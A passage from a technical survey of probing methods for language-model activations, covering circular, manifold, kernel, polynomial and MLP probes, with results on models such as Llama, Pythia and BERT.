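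*Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained one transformer on nine-digit addition and another on three-digit addition, then fitted circular probes for the last digit to both models' embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Test accuracy was 84% for the first model and 11% for the second, where guessing gives 10%. The probe evidently does not produce a circle from just any embeddings. The second model could still encode the last digit in a form that a circular probe cannot read, so the paper also used MLP and kernel-based probes.

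### One linear probe for each value

A researcher who doesn't know the shape of the manifold can divide the concept into values and fit one linear probe to each. Yocum and colleagues call the result a linear field probe when the probes together form a continuous family. It assigns a probe vector Ψ(z) to every value z of the concept, and the score for that value is

f(x, z) = x · Ψ(z)

This is an ordinary linear probe for each value z, so a single activation x gives a function over all the values of the concept. Such a function could be the network's belief about where an object is, with one score for each possible location.

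Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of the embedding Ψ fully determines which functions over the concept's values are linearly representable. The formula shows why, since the score is x₁Ψ₁(z) + … + x_dΨ_d(z), a weighted sum of the coordinates of Ψ. If Ψ(z) traces a flat circle, every available function is again a single wave, so no activation can represent the belief "June or December, but nothing in between". If Ψ also bends into two more dimensions, with coordinates cos 2z and sin 2z, functions with two peaks become available. Rotating the embedding changes the coordinates but not the set of available functions.

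*The Shape of Beliefs* applies the method to Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts were long lists of integers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and after about 100 numbers the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The researchers trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify which of nine possible means had generated the list. Held-out accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing.

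High accuracy alone does not show that the nine means lie on a curve, because a classifier that picks the highest of nine scores could also be accurate if they lay on a straight line. If t is the position on the line and class k has its centre at k, the score kt − k²/2 is highest for the class nearest to t. All nine probe vectors would then lie along the same direction. In Llama, the probe vectors pointed in different directions. They were similar for neighbouring means, and the similarity fell smoothly as the means moved apart, so the best direction for reading the mean turns gradually along the manifold.

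The researchers also tested whether a probe trained at the first layer to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 would transfer to other neighbouring pairs, such as 350 and 400, or 400 and 450. It worked only for nearby pairs, and its performance fell towards the chance level of 0.5 with distance, at about the same rate as the similarity between probe vectors. This is expected on a curve, because the direction from 300 to 350 is no longer the direction of increase further along. However, a transfer test is evidence of curvature only if the threshold moves with the pair, because a threshold fixed between 300 and 350 would put 400 and 450 on the same side even on a straight line.

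A probe vector points in the direction that best separates the activations for its value from the activations for other values, which may not be the direction in which those activations lie. The curve of probe vectors and the curve of activations can have different shapes, so *The Shape of Beliefs* analyses them separately. A researcher who wants the manifold itself has to estimate it from the activations.

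### The Manifold Probe

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes the Manifold Probe, a method that learns both the target and the manifold. A circular probe has fixed targets, the sine and the cosine, whereas the Manifold Probe searches for functions of the concept that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can predict. On a flat circle of months, it should find the sine and cosine (or a rotated version of them) without the researcher specifying either.

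It starts from a model of superposition:

x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

Here z is the value of the concept, such as a release year, and φ(z) is the corresponding point on the manifold. Everything else in the input is ξ, and η(ξ) is its contribution to the activation. Modell assumes that z and ξ are independent. The average contribution of the other content is then the same for every value of z, so the average activation for each value is φ(z) plus a constant.

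In practice, most years don't have enough examples for a reliable average in 4,096 dimensions. The Manifold Probe instead writes the manifold as a sum of a few features of the concept, each multiplied by a direction:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

#### Finding the features

The first stage looks for the function f(z) that the activations predict best. It minimises

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

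over f, w and b at the same time. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights. The third penalises bends in f, because otherwise f could wiggle to fit the noise in the training examples.

The error would be zero if f and w were zero everywhere, so f must have mean 0 and mean square 1 on the training data. The method finds the best feature, then repeatedly searches for the next best one that is uncorrelated with those already found. Each new feature is harder to predict than the one before, after accounting for the penalties.

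To make the search manageable, Modell builds f from a fixed set of basis functions, f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + … + β_m h_m(z), so that only the coefficients β are unknown. For release years, the basis functions are cubic splines, which are smooth bumps made from pieces of cubic polynomials.

For any given β, finding the best w is an ordinary regression with a penalty on the weights. Substituting that w back into the objective leaves a quadratic expression in β, and minimising it under the constraint on the mean square gives a generalised eigenvalue problem:

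Mβ = νΣβ, with M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and Σ = HᵀH/n

Each row of H contains the basis functions' values for one of the n training examples, with their means subtracted. The matrix A maps target values to the regression's predictions of them from the activations, so I − A maps them to the residuals. S encodes the penalty on bends. The eigenvalue ν equals the whole objective for that feature, so the features to keep are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

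#### Finding the directions

The second stage regresses the activations on each feature to find the direction u that the network uses for it. Since the features have mean 0 and mean square 1, this amounts to an average:

u_k = (1/n) Σᵢ f_k(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean activation. The vector w_k used to read a feature is generally different from u_k. To predict the feature well, w_k also has to cancel other content that overlaps with it, while u_k records how the activation moves when the feature changes.

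Combining the features and directions gives an estimated point on the manifold for every value of z. For a new activation, the method replaces each f_k(z) with its linear prediction, w_k · x + b_k. The map from the activation to the manifold is therefore linear, and only the map from the label to the manifold is nonlinear. The learned function f takes only the label as input, so it can't extract anything from the activation that a weighted sum would miss.

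#### Release dates and places in Llama 2-7b

Modell tested the method on two datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected to show that language models represent time and space linearly. One contains 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other contains 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell gave Llama 2-7b a short description of each, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and recorded the activation on the last token. Modell used half of the examples for training and half for testing.

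For release dates, the most predictable feature at every layer was almost exactly the year itself. An ordinary linear probe for the year therefore already used nearly the best single target, and the gain came from the further features. Modell took the first five features at layer 16 and rotated them so that each was close to zero over most of the period. The rotated features roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R² values on the test set of 0.444, 0.423, 0.391, 0.369 and 0.338. A linear probe can thus recover some information about the decade beyond a general trend from early to late, but more than half of the variance in each feature remains unexplained.

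For places, by contrast, the best feature was more predictable than either latitude or longitude. Three features stood out from the rest at every layer. After a similar rotation, many of the first 32 features picked out individual states. Latitude and longitude are apparently not the most readable description of location in this model.

In both datasets, the features became more predictable through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

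#### Steering along the manifold

To test whether Llama 2-7b uses the time manifold, Modell asked it for the release dates of 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade. He fitted a three-dimensional manifold at each of the 32 layers. For each target year, he added the manifold's point for that year, scaled by 100, to the activation on the last token of the title, and measured the probability that the model answered within two years of the target. With 70 target years and 32 layers, this made 2,240 interventions per prompt.

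The interventions had some success in moving the model's answers towards the target year. They worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and the effect also varied a lot with the target. Except for targets in the 1950s, steering hardly changed how often the model answered with a year, so the interventions did not work merely by impairing the model's ability to answer.

The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although the dates were still about as readable there. Presumably the model had by then passed the information to later tokens, where the intervention could not affect it. A probe's success at layer 25 would therefore be weak evidence that the model still uses the date at that position.

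Modell compared the steered answers with those of the unmodified model. The comparison is evidence that the manifold's directions affect the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on following a curve. Comparing the results with steering along a single direction for the year would test that.

#### When the concept is not independent

The independence assumption is strong for real text. Hip-hop songs, for example, are rare before 1980, so a song's genre is related to its release year. The average activation for a given year is φ(z) plus the average contribution of the genres common in that year, and the method cannot separate the two. The same problem arises with places. Spanish names are more common in the Southwest, so a feature that seems to identify New Mexico could partly reflect the language of the name.

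The contributions of two concepts also may not be additive. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, the model's representation of a distribution depended on both its mean and its spread, but adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread did not reconstruct the full surface. A manifold fitted at one spread would therefore have the wrong shape at another.

The method also needs many more labelled examples than the activations have coordinates. Modell estimates that this might mean tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models. When fewer are available, he suggests first reducing the activations to their leading principal components, though this could discard a concept that accounts for little of the variance.

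### Affine subspaces for concepts with many values

Sometimes a researcher needs only the region of activation space that a concept occupies, and not the shape within it. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026, models a concept with many values as a flat region:

b + a₁l₁ + … + a_r l_r

The vectors l₁ to l_r are the region's directions, the numbers a₁ to a_r locate a point within it, and the offset b moves it away from the origin. The region is a line when r = 1 and a plane when r = 2. The researchers measure precision (whether the recovered region contains only the concept) and recall (whether it covers all of the concept's values). They also steer the model by sampling points from the region, which produces varied behaviour related to the concept, whereas steering with a single direction can only produce more or less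 of the same behaviour.

The directions can come from an ordinary linear classifier. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) includes this method among five supervised ways of estimating a concept's subspace. A classifier for the seven days of the week has seven weight vectors, and it distinguishes the days within the space those vectors span.

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, found that several dimensions consistently worked better than one across concepts in Gemma-3-1B, but that adding more helped only slightly. It also compared versions with and without the offset and concluded that finding the concept's centre may matter at least as much as finding its exact directions.

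Finding a flat region that contains a curve doesn't determine the curve's shape. The plane of the weekday circle includes the circle's centre, and Gupta and colleagues found that Llama's activations move towards the centre when the day is uncertain. A point sampled from the plane may therefore correspond to no particular day. If the shape matters, the researcher still has to fit a curve or clusters inside the subspace.

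### What the researcher has to know first

Every method in this section needs labels that capture the relevant distinctions. A circular probe needs a cyclic concept and a period, or a range of periods to try. A linear field probe needs a list of values to cover. The Manifold Probe needs a coordinate for the concept, such as a year or a location, and basis functions suited to it. Tiblias and colleagues' method, which compares candidate shapes for a set of labels, can help choose between a circle and a line, but only if the right shape is among the candidates.

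Learning the target does not remove this requirement, as the Othello board shows. If a researcher gives the Manifold Probe only the colour of each disc, the method can do no more than an ordinary linear probe for black and white, because every function of a two-valued label is a constant plus a multiple of that label. She has to suspect that whose turn it is matters before she would think to supply that too. If she does supply it, the product of colour and turn becomes a possible target, and the method could find "mine" and "yours" by itself.

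Finer labels often solve the problem when they are available. On the straight line of temperatures in the previous section, a linear probe cannot detect "mild", but it can predict the temperature, and the researcher can then check whether the prediction falls between the two limits. For "near a solstice", she can predict the sine and cosine of the date and calculate the answer from the angle. In the grammar example, she can probe separately for the number of the subject and the number of the verb, then compare them.

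In each of these cases, the researcher does the nonlinear step herself, after the probe. This keeps the step visible, but she has to know what it is. She can't use any of these methods to find a concept she has no labels for, or to discover that a yes-or-no label combines features she hasn't thought of. Engels and colleagues found their circles with sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. But *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* leaves out such unsupervised methods because a researcher cannot direct them at a given concept. If she has only a yes-or-no label that no linear probe can predict, the nonlinear step has to go into the probe.

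## Kernel and polynomial probes

A kernel probe scores a new activation by its similarity to the training activations. A polynomial probe multiplies coordinates together before taking a weighted sum. Both probes include a nonlinear step, but training still only has to find a list of weights.

### A score made of similarities

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two activations are. To fit a kernel probe, a researcher first fills in a table with one row and one column per training example. The entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ). This table is the Gram matrix, K. The probe's score for a new activation x is

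s(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + α_n k(x_n, x) + b

where x₁ to x_n are the training activations and each αᵢ is a learned weight. An example with a positive weight raises the score of activations that resemble it, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

Kernel ridge regression leaves out b and finds the weights by solving (K + λI)α = y, where y lists the targets (1 for yes and −1 for no) and λ sets the penalty on large weights. A support vector classifier looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, which gives most examples a weight of zero; the rest are the support vectors. Both calculations use the training activations only through the table.

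The simplest kernel is the dot product, k(x, x′) = x · x′. The score is then w · x + b with w = α₁x₁ + … + α_n x_n, which is a linear probe. A polynomial kernel raises the dot product to a power:

k(x, x′) = (x · x′ + c)ᵐ

With two coordinates, c = 1 and m = 2, this equals the ordinary dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), where

Φ(x) = (1, √2 x₁, √2 x₂, x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²)

and the subscripts now number the coordinates. The probe is therefore a linear probe on six features, and the kernel computes their dot product without ever forming them. Researchers call this the kernel trick.

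XOR is a good test. In the grammar example, the four combinations of subject and verb number are the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the concept is that the subject and verb differ in number. Under the kernel above, each corner has a similarity of 9 to itself and 1 to each of the others. If the two yes corners have a weight of 1, the two no corners have a weight of −1, and the constant is zero, then each yes corner scores 9 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 8 and each no corner scores −8. The score expands to −8 times the product of the two features. With the plain dot product, the same weights give zero at all four corners.

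### What the bandwidth does

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, depends only on the distance between two activations:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²))

It is 1 when the activations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast.

Take the seven weekdays evenly spaced around a unit circle, and the concept "Monday or Thursday", which no linear probe in that plane can read. An RBF probe needs only two similarities:

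s(x) = k(Monday, x) + k(Thursday, x) − 1/2

With σ = 0.5, neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.22, and all other pairs are below 0.01. Monday and Thursday score about 0.5, and every other day scores −0.27 or lower. With σ = 2, the kernel is so wide that the sum of the first two terms is 1.62 on Monday and 1.65 on Tuesday, so no threshold can separate Monday and Thursday from the other days with these weights.

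At a very small bandwidth, the nearest training example dominates the sum. If σ = 0.1 and two examples are at distances 1 and 1.2, the similarity to the closer one is about 3.6 billion times larger. With weights of similar size, the probe behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier. But both similarities are tiny, so the constant b can determine the prediction when the input is far from any training example.

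At a very large bandwidth, the probe becomes almost linear. For small u, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u, so

s(x) ≈ constant + (Σαᵢxᵢ) · x / σ² − (Σαᵢ)‖x‖² / (2σ²)

A support vector classifier requires its signed weights to sum to zero. This removes the last term and leaves a linear score, provided the penalty stops the weights from growing enough to bring back the neglected terms. Choosing σ on validation data therefore selects a point between these extremes, and a very large best value suggests that the kernel is unnecessary.

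Distance is a poor measure of similarity when most coordinates are unrelated to the concept. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the yes and no groups are 4 apart along a single direction. A linear probe that found this direction would be right about 98% of the time. The squared distance between two activations from the same group averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of about 181. The average for two activations from different groups is only 16 higher. A Gaussian kernel with 2σ² = 4,096 therefore gives typical similarities of 0.1353 within a group and 0.1348 between groups.

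Projecting the activations onto ten directions that include the right one reduces the average squared distance within a group to 20 and its standard deviation to about 9, so the extra 16 becomes detectable. Real activations are less extreme than this example because a few directions usually account for much of the variance.

The choice of projection matters. Principal components need no labels, but they can drop the concept. Lee and Kondor probed Pythia-410m for whether a word was singular or plural. A linear probe on all 1,024 coordinates had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.929, while a quadratic probe on the 64 leading principal components had 0.855. The alternative is to learn the projection from labels, on the training data only. (For RBF probes on bias data, see "Comparing a nonlinear probe with a linear one".)

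### Concept Activation Regions

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) replace the concept activation vector with a kernel probe. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. They argue that training a classifier does not ensure that such a vector exists. For example, a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras needs to separate the four animals linearly in its last hidden layer. But the clusters for tigers and zebras may lie at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, in which case no linear probe can separate the striped animals from the others.

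They instead assume that activations close together in a dense region share the same label. Their measure of a concept's presence is a difference between two average similarities:

ρ(x) = (1/N) Σ k(x, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ k(x, qᵢ)

where p₁ to p_N are activations with the concept and q₁ to q_N are activations without it. The sign of ρ could serve as a probe, but every prediction would require all 2N similarities. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a support vector classifier with an RBF kernel, which needs only the support vectors. The concept activation region is the set of points where this classifier answers yes.

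They tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of bird. Each probe had 200 training examples with the concept and 200 without, and a balanced test set of 100. The RBF probes were more accurate than the linear ones overall, with the widest gap in the later layers. For 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, the RBF probes averaged 93% in the last hidden layer of an Inception-v3 network. In a ResNet-50 trained on the same birds, RBF probes reached 89% and linear probes 87%. Tuning the kernel and its width did not improve results on the bird concepts. On the digits, the Matérn kernel fitted the training data perfectly but did worse than RBF on validation data.

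Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the gap in later layers partly to those layers being smaller. The digit network's last hidden layer has only five units, so at most six cluster centres can be affinely independent there. A linear probe therefore cannot separate some groupings of the ten digits.

The higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the concepts themselves. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that they could tie unambiguously to the network's classes. Every 8, for example, counts as having a loop. A kernel probe can therefore label 8s correctly by detecting their cluster, even if the network doesn't represent loops separately from digits. The linear probes were also trained differently, so part of the gap may not be due to the kernel.

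A second comparison has a similar weakness. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the fraction of each class that fell inside the concept's region with the true fraction according to human labels. The correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For the standard score based on concept activation vectors, they were only 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. But that score measures how often a small push along the vector would raise the probability of the class, not how often the concept occurs. An accurate probe would give a high correlation for the region-based score whether or not the network used the concept.

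In a small text network trained on film reviews, an RBF probe for positive adjectives correctly classified 87% of 60 held-out sentences. All the sentences without positive adjectives came from a collection of poems, so the probe may have learned to recognise poetry instead.

#### Invariance to rotations and shifts

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that an RBF probe makes the same predictions after any transformation that preserves distances, such as a rotation, a reflection or a shift of all the activations. The table of similarities between training examples stays the same. The classifier's weights and constant also stay the same, because the optimisation problem that determines them depends only on that table and the labels. A new activation keeps its distance to every training example, so its score doesn't change.

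Stretching one axis does change the distances. A network's next layer could shrink the corresponding weights to cancel the stretch and keep the output the same, but the RBF probe's predictions might still change.

### A kernel for sentence structure

Some concepts belong to pairs of words. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, and the syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, fits a matrix B so that ‖Bx − Bx′‖ approximates this distance for the activations x and x′ of any two words in a sentence. An algorithm then builds a tree by choosing the links that connect all the words with the smallest total predicted distance.

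White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept B but measured the distance with a kernel. Any valid kernel defines a distance through d² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′). For the RBF kernel applied after B, this gives

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bx − Bx′‖² / (2σ²))

The learned weights are still the entries of B, so the kernel adds none. White and colleagues tested the probes on multilingual BERT in six languages and counted the percentage of tree links that each recovered:

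| Language | Linear | Polynomial | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 |

The RBF gains were statistically significant in every language, and White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. The formula for d² makes this doubtful. For any fixed B, the RBF distance increases whenever the linear distance does, so both rank pairs of words in the same order. Because the tree depends only on that order, using the B from a trained RBF probe with the linear distance would recover the same tree.

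The improvement must therefore come from training, which finds a better B. White and colleagues point out that the exponential makes the training signal fade for distant words, so the fit concentrates on close pairs, which determine the tree. This is also consistent with their results on the other measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs, where the RBF probe did worse than the linear one in English, Finnish and Korean. The polynomial kernel can change the order of the distances, and it recovered more links than the linear probe only in English and Tamil.

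White and colleagues also suggest that the RBF kernel suits BERT because its attention weights are exponentials of a similarity between activations. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and again found the RBF version more effective than the linear probe on BERT. A better training signal could produce the same gain, so neither result shows whether syntax is encoded nonlinearly.

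### Erasing a concept under one kernel

If a kernel probe finds everything the activations contain about a concept, removing what it uses should leave nothing for other probes. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, using gender in GloVe word vectors and BERT. They trained a classifier to predict gender against a projection that removes a direction to make the classifier fail. After a linear projection, a kernel classifier could still identify gender with over 99% accuracy.

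They then moved the contest into the kernel's feature space. Doing this directly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, which rules out training sets of more than a few hundred. They therefore used the Nyström approximation, which treats the table of similarities as having a low rank L and gives each activation L explicit features, so that the contest is linear again. Finally, they trained an MLP to turn each original activation into one whose kernel features lacked the concept.

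Erasing gender with one kernel protected the activations against a classifier with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. A concept that an RBF probe fails to find may therefore still be available to a polynomial probe or an MLP. The same is true of an erased concept that a probe can't detect with the kernel used to erase it.

### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

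The sensitivity of RBF probes to stretching raises a broader question about which probes depend on arbitrary features of a network's coordinates. Lee and Kondor start from two models that give identical output scores on every input. At the last layer, each model multiplies its activation by a readout matrix to get one score per possible token. If the activations are h and h* and the matrices are Λ and Λ*, then

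Λ*h*(x) = Λh(x) for every input x

Suppose that both matrices have full column rank, meaning that no two different activations give the same scores. The equation then has only one solution for h*:

h*(x) = Mh(x), with M = (Λ*ᵀΛ*)⁻¹Λ*ᵀΛ

The matrix M is the same for every input, and it is unique if the activations span the whole space. If the readout includes biases, a change in the biases can cancel a shift of the activations, so the general relation is h* = Mh + t. This affine map can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the activations but cannot bend them.

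If the outputs agree only approximately, the aligned activations also agree approximately, with a root-mean-square error of at most the output error divided by the smallest singular value of Λ*. When the readout matrix is nearly degenerate, the activations can therefore differ greatly even if the outputs almost match.

Lee and Kondor then ask for a family of probes that can compute the same scores before and after any invertible affine map. They also require the family to be finite-dimensional, meaning that every score is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. They prove that the only nonzero families of continuous scores that meet both requirements are those consisting of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-1 family.

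A single coordinate x shows why the family can't contain non-polynomial functions. If it contains eˣ, it must also contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, because stretching the axis produces them. None is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list is enough. Sine waves and RBF bumps have the same problem, because each new width gives a new function. A polynomial of degree 2 still has degree 2 after the axis is stretched or shifted. Shifting x² by t gives x² + 2tx + t², so a family that contains x² must also contain x and the constants. With several coordinates, rotating the axes turns squares into products such as x₁x₂, so the family must contain those too.

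Simplifying a quadratic probe by keeping only a few products of coordinates is therefore risky. In a test with 64 coordinates, Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic probe and a sparse one with 50 terms, then applied 20 random affine maps. They could rewrite the full quadratic for the new coordinates with an error of about 10⁻¹¹. The sparse probe, restricted to the same 50 terms, had an average R² of −18.3, far worse than always predicting the mean.

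An MLP probe can absorb any affine map into its first layer without adding hidden units, so the theorem does not show that MLP probes are unstable. MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units fail the theorem's other requirement, that the probes form a linear family, because the sum of two MLPs generally needs more hidden units than either one. The low-rank quadratic probes that Lee and Kondor recommend don't form such a family either, although they all lie inside one.

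The exact symmetry also holds only at the last layer. Earlier activations pass through attention and nonlinear units before the readout, so two models with the same outputs could have middle layers that differ by more than an affine map. Most of Lee and Kondor's Pythia experiments use middle layers, where the theorem does not apply and can at most motivate their approach.

In practice, a penalty on large weights makes even a stable family depend somewhat on the coordinates, because stretching an axis changes how strongly the penalty affects it. When Lee and Kondor retrained probes on Pythia-70m after 20 random affine maps, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.0008 for linear probes and 0.0040 for full quadratic ones. Both are too small to matter for most comparisons.

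### Where a second degree helps

In Lee and Kondor's XOR test, the linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and the full quadratic probe had 1.000. They also tested the sign-change rule with N arcs, for every N from 2 to 8. Polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at about 0.50, while those of degree N reached 0.985 to 0.995 on held-out points.

They tested language using subject–verb agreement in three Pythia models. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical categories, such as part of speech, number and tense. Another probe then had to predict whether a subject and a verb agreed in number, using the 30 scores for each word.

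They compared a linear probe, a full quadratic probe with 1,830 quadratic features, and a rank-1 quadratic probe. The rank-1 probe has a single product of two linear scores, plus a linear term:

s(x) = α(u · x + u₀)(v · x + v₀) + w · x + b

This suits the task, because u can pick out the number of the subject and v the number of the verb. The AUCs on held-out pairs were:

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
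|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe overfitted. Its AUC on the 4,000 training pairs was at least 0.995 in every model, 0.13 to 0.18 above its held-out AUC. For the rank-1 probe, the difference was at most 0.03. The linear probe did better than chance even though agreement is an XOR-type label, probably because singular words outnumber plural ones, so more of the agreeing pairs have two singular words than two plural ones.

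Agreement is quadratic by construction here because it depends on the product of two number features. Lee and Kondor also took the subject and the verb from different sentences to prevent the probes from using clues about the sentence. The network therefore never processed the two words together and could not have represented whether they agreed. The gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points measures how much it helps to let the probe multiply the features, and is not evidence of a quadratic representation inside Pythia.

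A researcher who correctly suspects which product matters may not need to train a quadratic probe. In a related test on Pythia-410m, thresholding the number scores for the two words and comparing the results gave a balanced accuracy of 0.805. A trained linear probe on the scores reached 0.705, and one with products of the scores reached 0.863. Using the raw activations gave only 0.730, even with products of matching coordinates.

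The same approach can combine existing monitors. Lee and Kondor defined a policy mismatch as either complying with a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one, which is an XOR-type combination of the prompt's risk and the model's refusal. A rank-1 quadratic probe on the two scores had an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear probe.

Many concepts can be probed without quadratic terms. For singular versus plural words in Pythia-70m, the full quadratic probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.917, compared with 0.919 for the linear probe. For combinations such as "a singular noun that is the subject", quadratic probes on the scores raised the AUC by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and cubic probes added at most another 0.1.

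### Counting the weights

A full quadratic probe has one weight for each square and each product of two coordinates, as well as the linear weights and the constant. For d coordinates this makes d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1. The rank-1 version has two vectors with their constants, one multiplier and a linear probe, for a total of 3(d + 1) + 1. At 4,096 coordinates, the size of an activation in Mistral 7B, the numbers are:

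| Probe | Learned weights |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Rank-1 quadratic with a linear term | 12,292 |
| Full quadratic | 8,394,753 |
| Full cubic | about 11.5 billion |
| Kernel probe with 2,000 training examples | 2,001 |

A full cubic probe would have more weights than Mistral 7B itself. Even the quadratic probe takes a lot of compute at much smaller sizes. Lee and Kondor needed 44 minutes to fit it on Pythia-70m's 512 coordinates, compared with 38 seconds for the linear probe. At 768 coordinates, the quadratic probe exceeded their computing budget.

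The kernel probe's small parameter count is misleading because the probe also has to store up to 2,000 training activations, or about 8.2 million numbers. The count also doesn't limit what the probe can fit. An RBF kernel's table of similarities is invertible whenever the training activations are all different, so without a penalty the probe can fit any training labels exactly, including random ones. The bandwidth and the penalty limit the fit instead, so researchers should report both with any RBF result.

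## MLP probes

An MLP probe learns from the labels which functions of the activation to combine, whereas an RBF probe's bandwidth or a polynomial probe's degree determines the available functions in advance. A few learned functions are often enough, but fitting an MLP involves more choices, and two fits to the same data can differ.

### Folds in the score

With one hidden layer of m units, the score is

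s(x) = a₁ ReLU(u₁ · x + c₁) + … + a_m ReLU(u_m · x + c_m) + b

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each uᵢ is a list of weights, one per coordinate of the activation, and aᵢ, cᵢ and b are single numbers. Training adjusts all of them together.

Each hidden unit is a linear probe that outputs zero wherever its score would be negative. It adds nothing to the MLP's score on one side of the hyperplane uᵢ · x + cᵢ = 0 and a constant slope on the other, so the MLP's score changes slope at that hyperplane. Ten hyperplanes can cut a 4,096-dimensional space into as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, each with its own linear formula for the score.

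XOR needs only two units. In the grammar example, where x₁ and x₂ record the number of the subject and of the verb as 1 or −1, the network

s = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 1

equals |x₁ − x₂| − 1. It scores 1 at the two corners where subject and verb differ and −1 at the other two.

The same design separates two opposite arcs of a circle. With June at 0° and December at 180°, the network

s = ReLU(cos θ) + ReLU(−cos θ) − cos 30°

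is positive exactly when θ is within 30° of either solstice.

When a concept covers several arcs of the circle, each hidden unit can cover one. The function ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − cos h) is a hump over the arc that extends an angle h to either side of φ, and it is zero elsewhere. For example, a probe can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday on an evenly spaced weekday circle with three humps, one centred on each day, and cos h = 0.7. Each hump reaches 0.3 at its own day and is zero at the other six, because the cosine of the angle between neighbouring days is only 0.62. The sum of the three humps minus 0.15 is therefore positive on the three chosen days and negative on the other four. Three units are enough for any of the 128 labellings of the week, since none has more than three separate runs of days labelled yes. With 4,096 coordinates, this probe would have 12,295 weights, far fewer than the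 full cubic polynomial.

### Choosing the settings

These networks show what a small MLP can represent, but training has to find suitable weights, usually by gradient descent from a random start, so the result depends on the probe's training as well as its size.

The first choice is the width, or number of hidden units. A probe with one hidden layer has m(d + 2) + 1 weights for d coordinates and m units, counting the constants. At 4,096 coordinates, this gives:

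| Hidden width | Weights | Weights per example, with 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 4,097 | 2 |
| 2 | 8,197 | 4 |
| 10 | 40,981 | 20 |
| 256 | 1,049,089 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 4,098,001 | 2,049 |

High training accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has learned a real pattern at any of these widths, even for the linear probe. A wider probe can fit noise more easily, so it is sensible to start with a few units and add more only while validation accuracy improves. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which probes robot-control models for how close a task is to completion, tries a range of widths and trains each probe on shuffled labels as well (see "Control tasks and selectivity").

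Reducing the number of coordinates also reduces the number of weights in the probe. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, used 2,000 examples with 10,752 coordinates each. Keeping only 128 principal components reduced an MLP with 256 hidden units from about 2.75 million weights to 33,795 on a task with three classes. The MLP beat the linear probe by about 7 percentage points on that task, reaching 75.3% at the best layer. On a second task, both probes reached about 80%, and the linear probe had the higher AUC. The 128 components held only 52.7% of the variance at layer 22, so the reduction may have discarded useful information.

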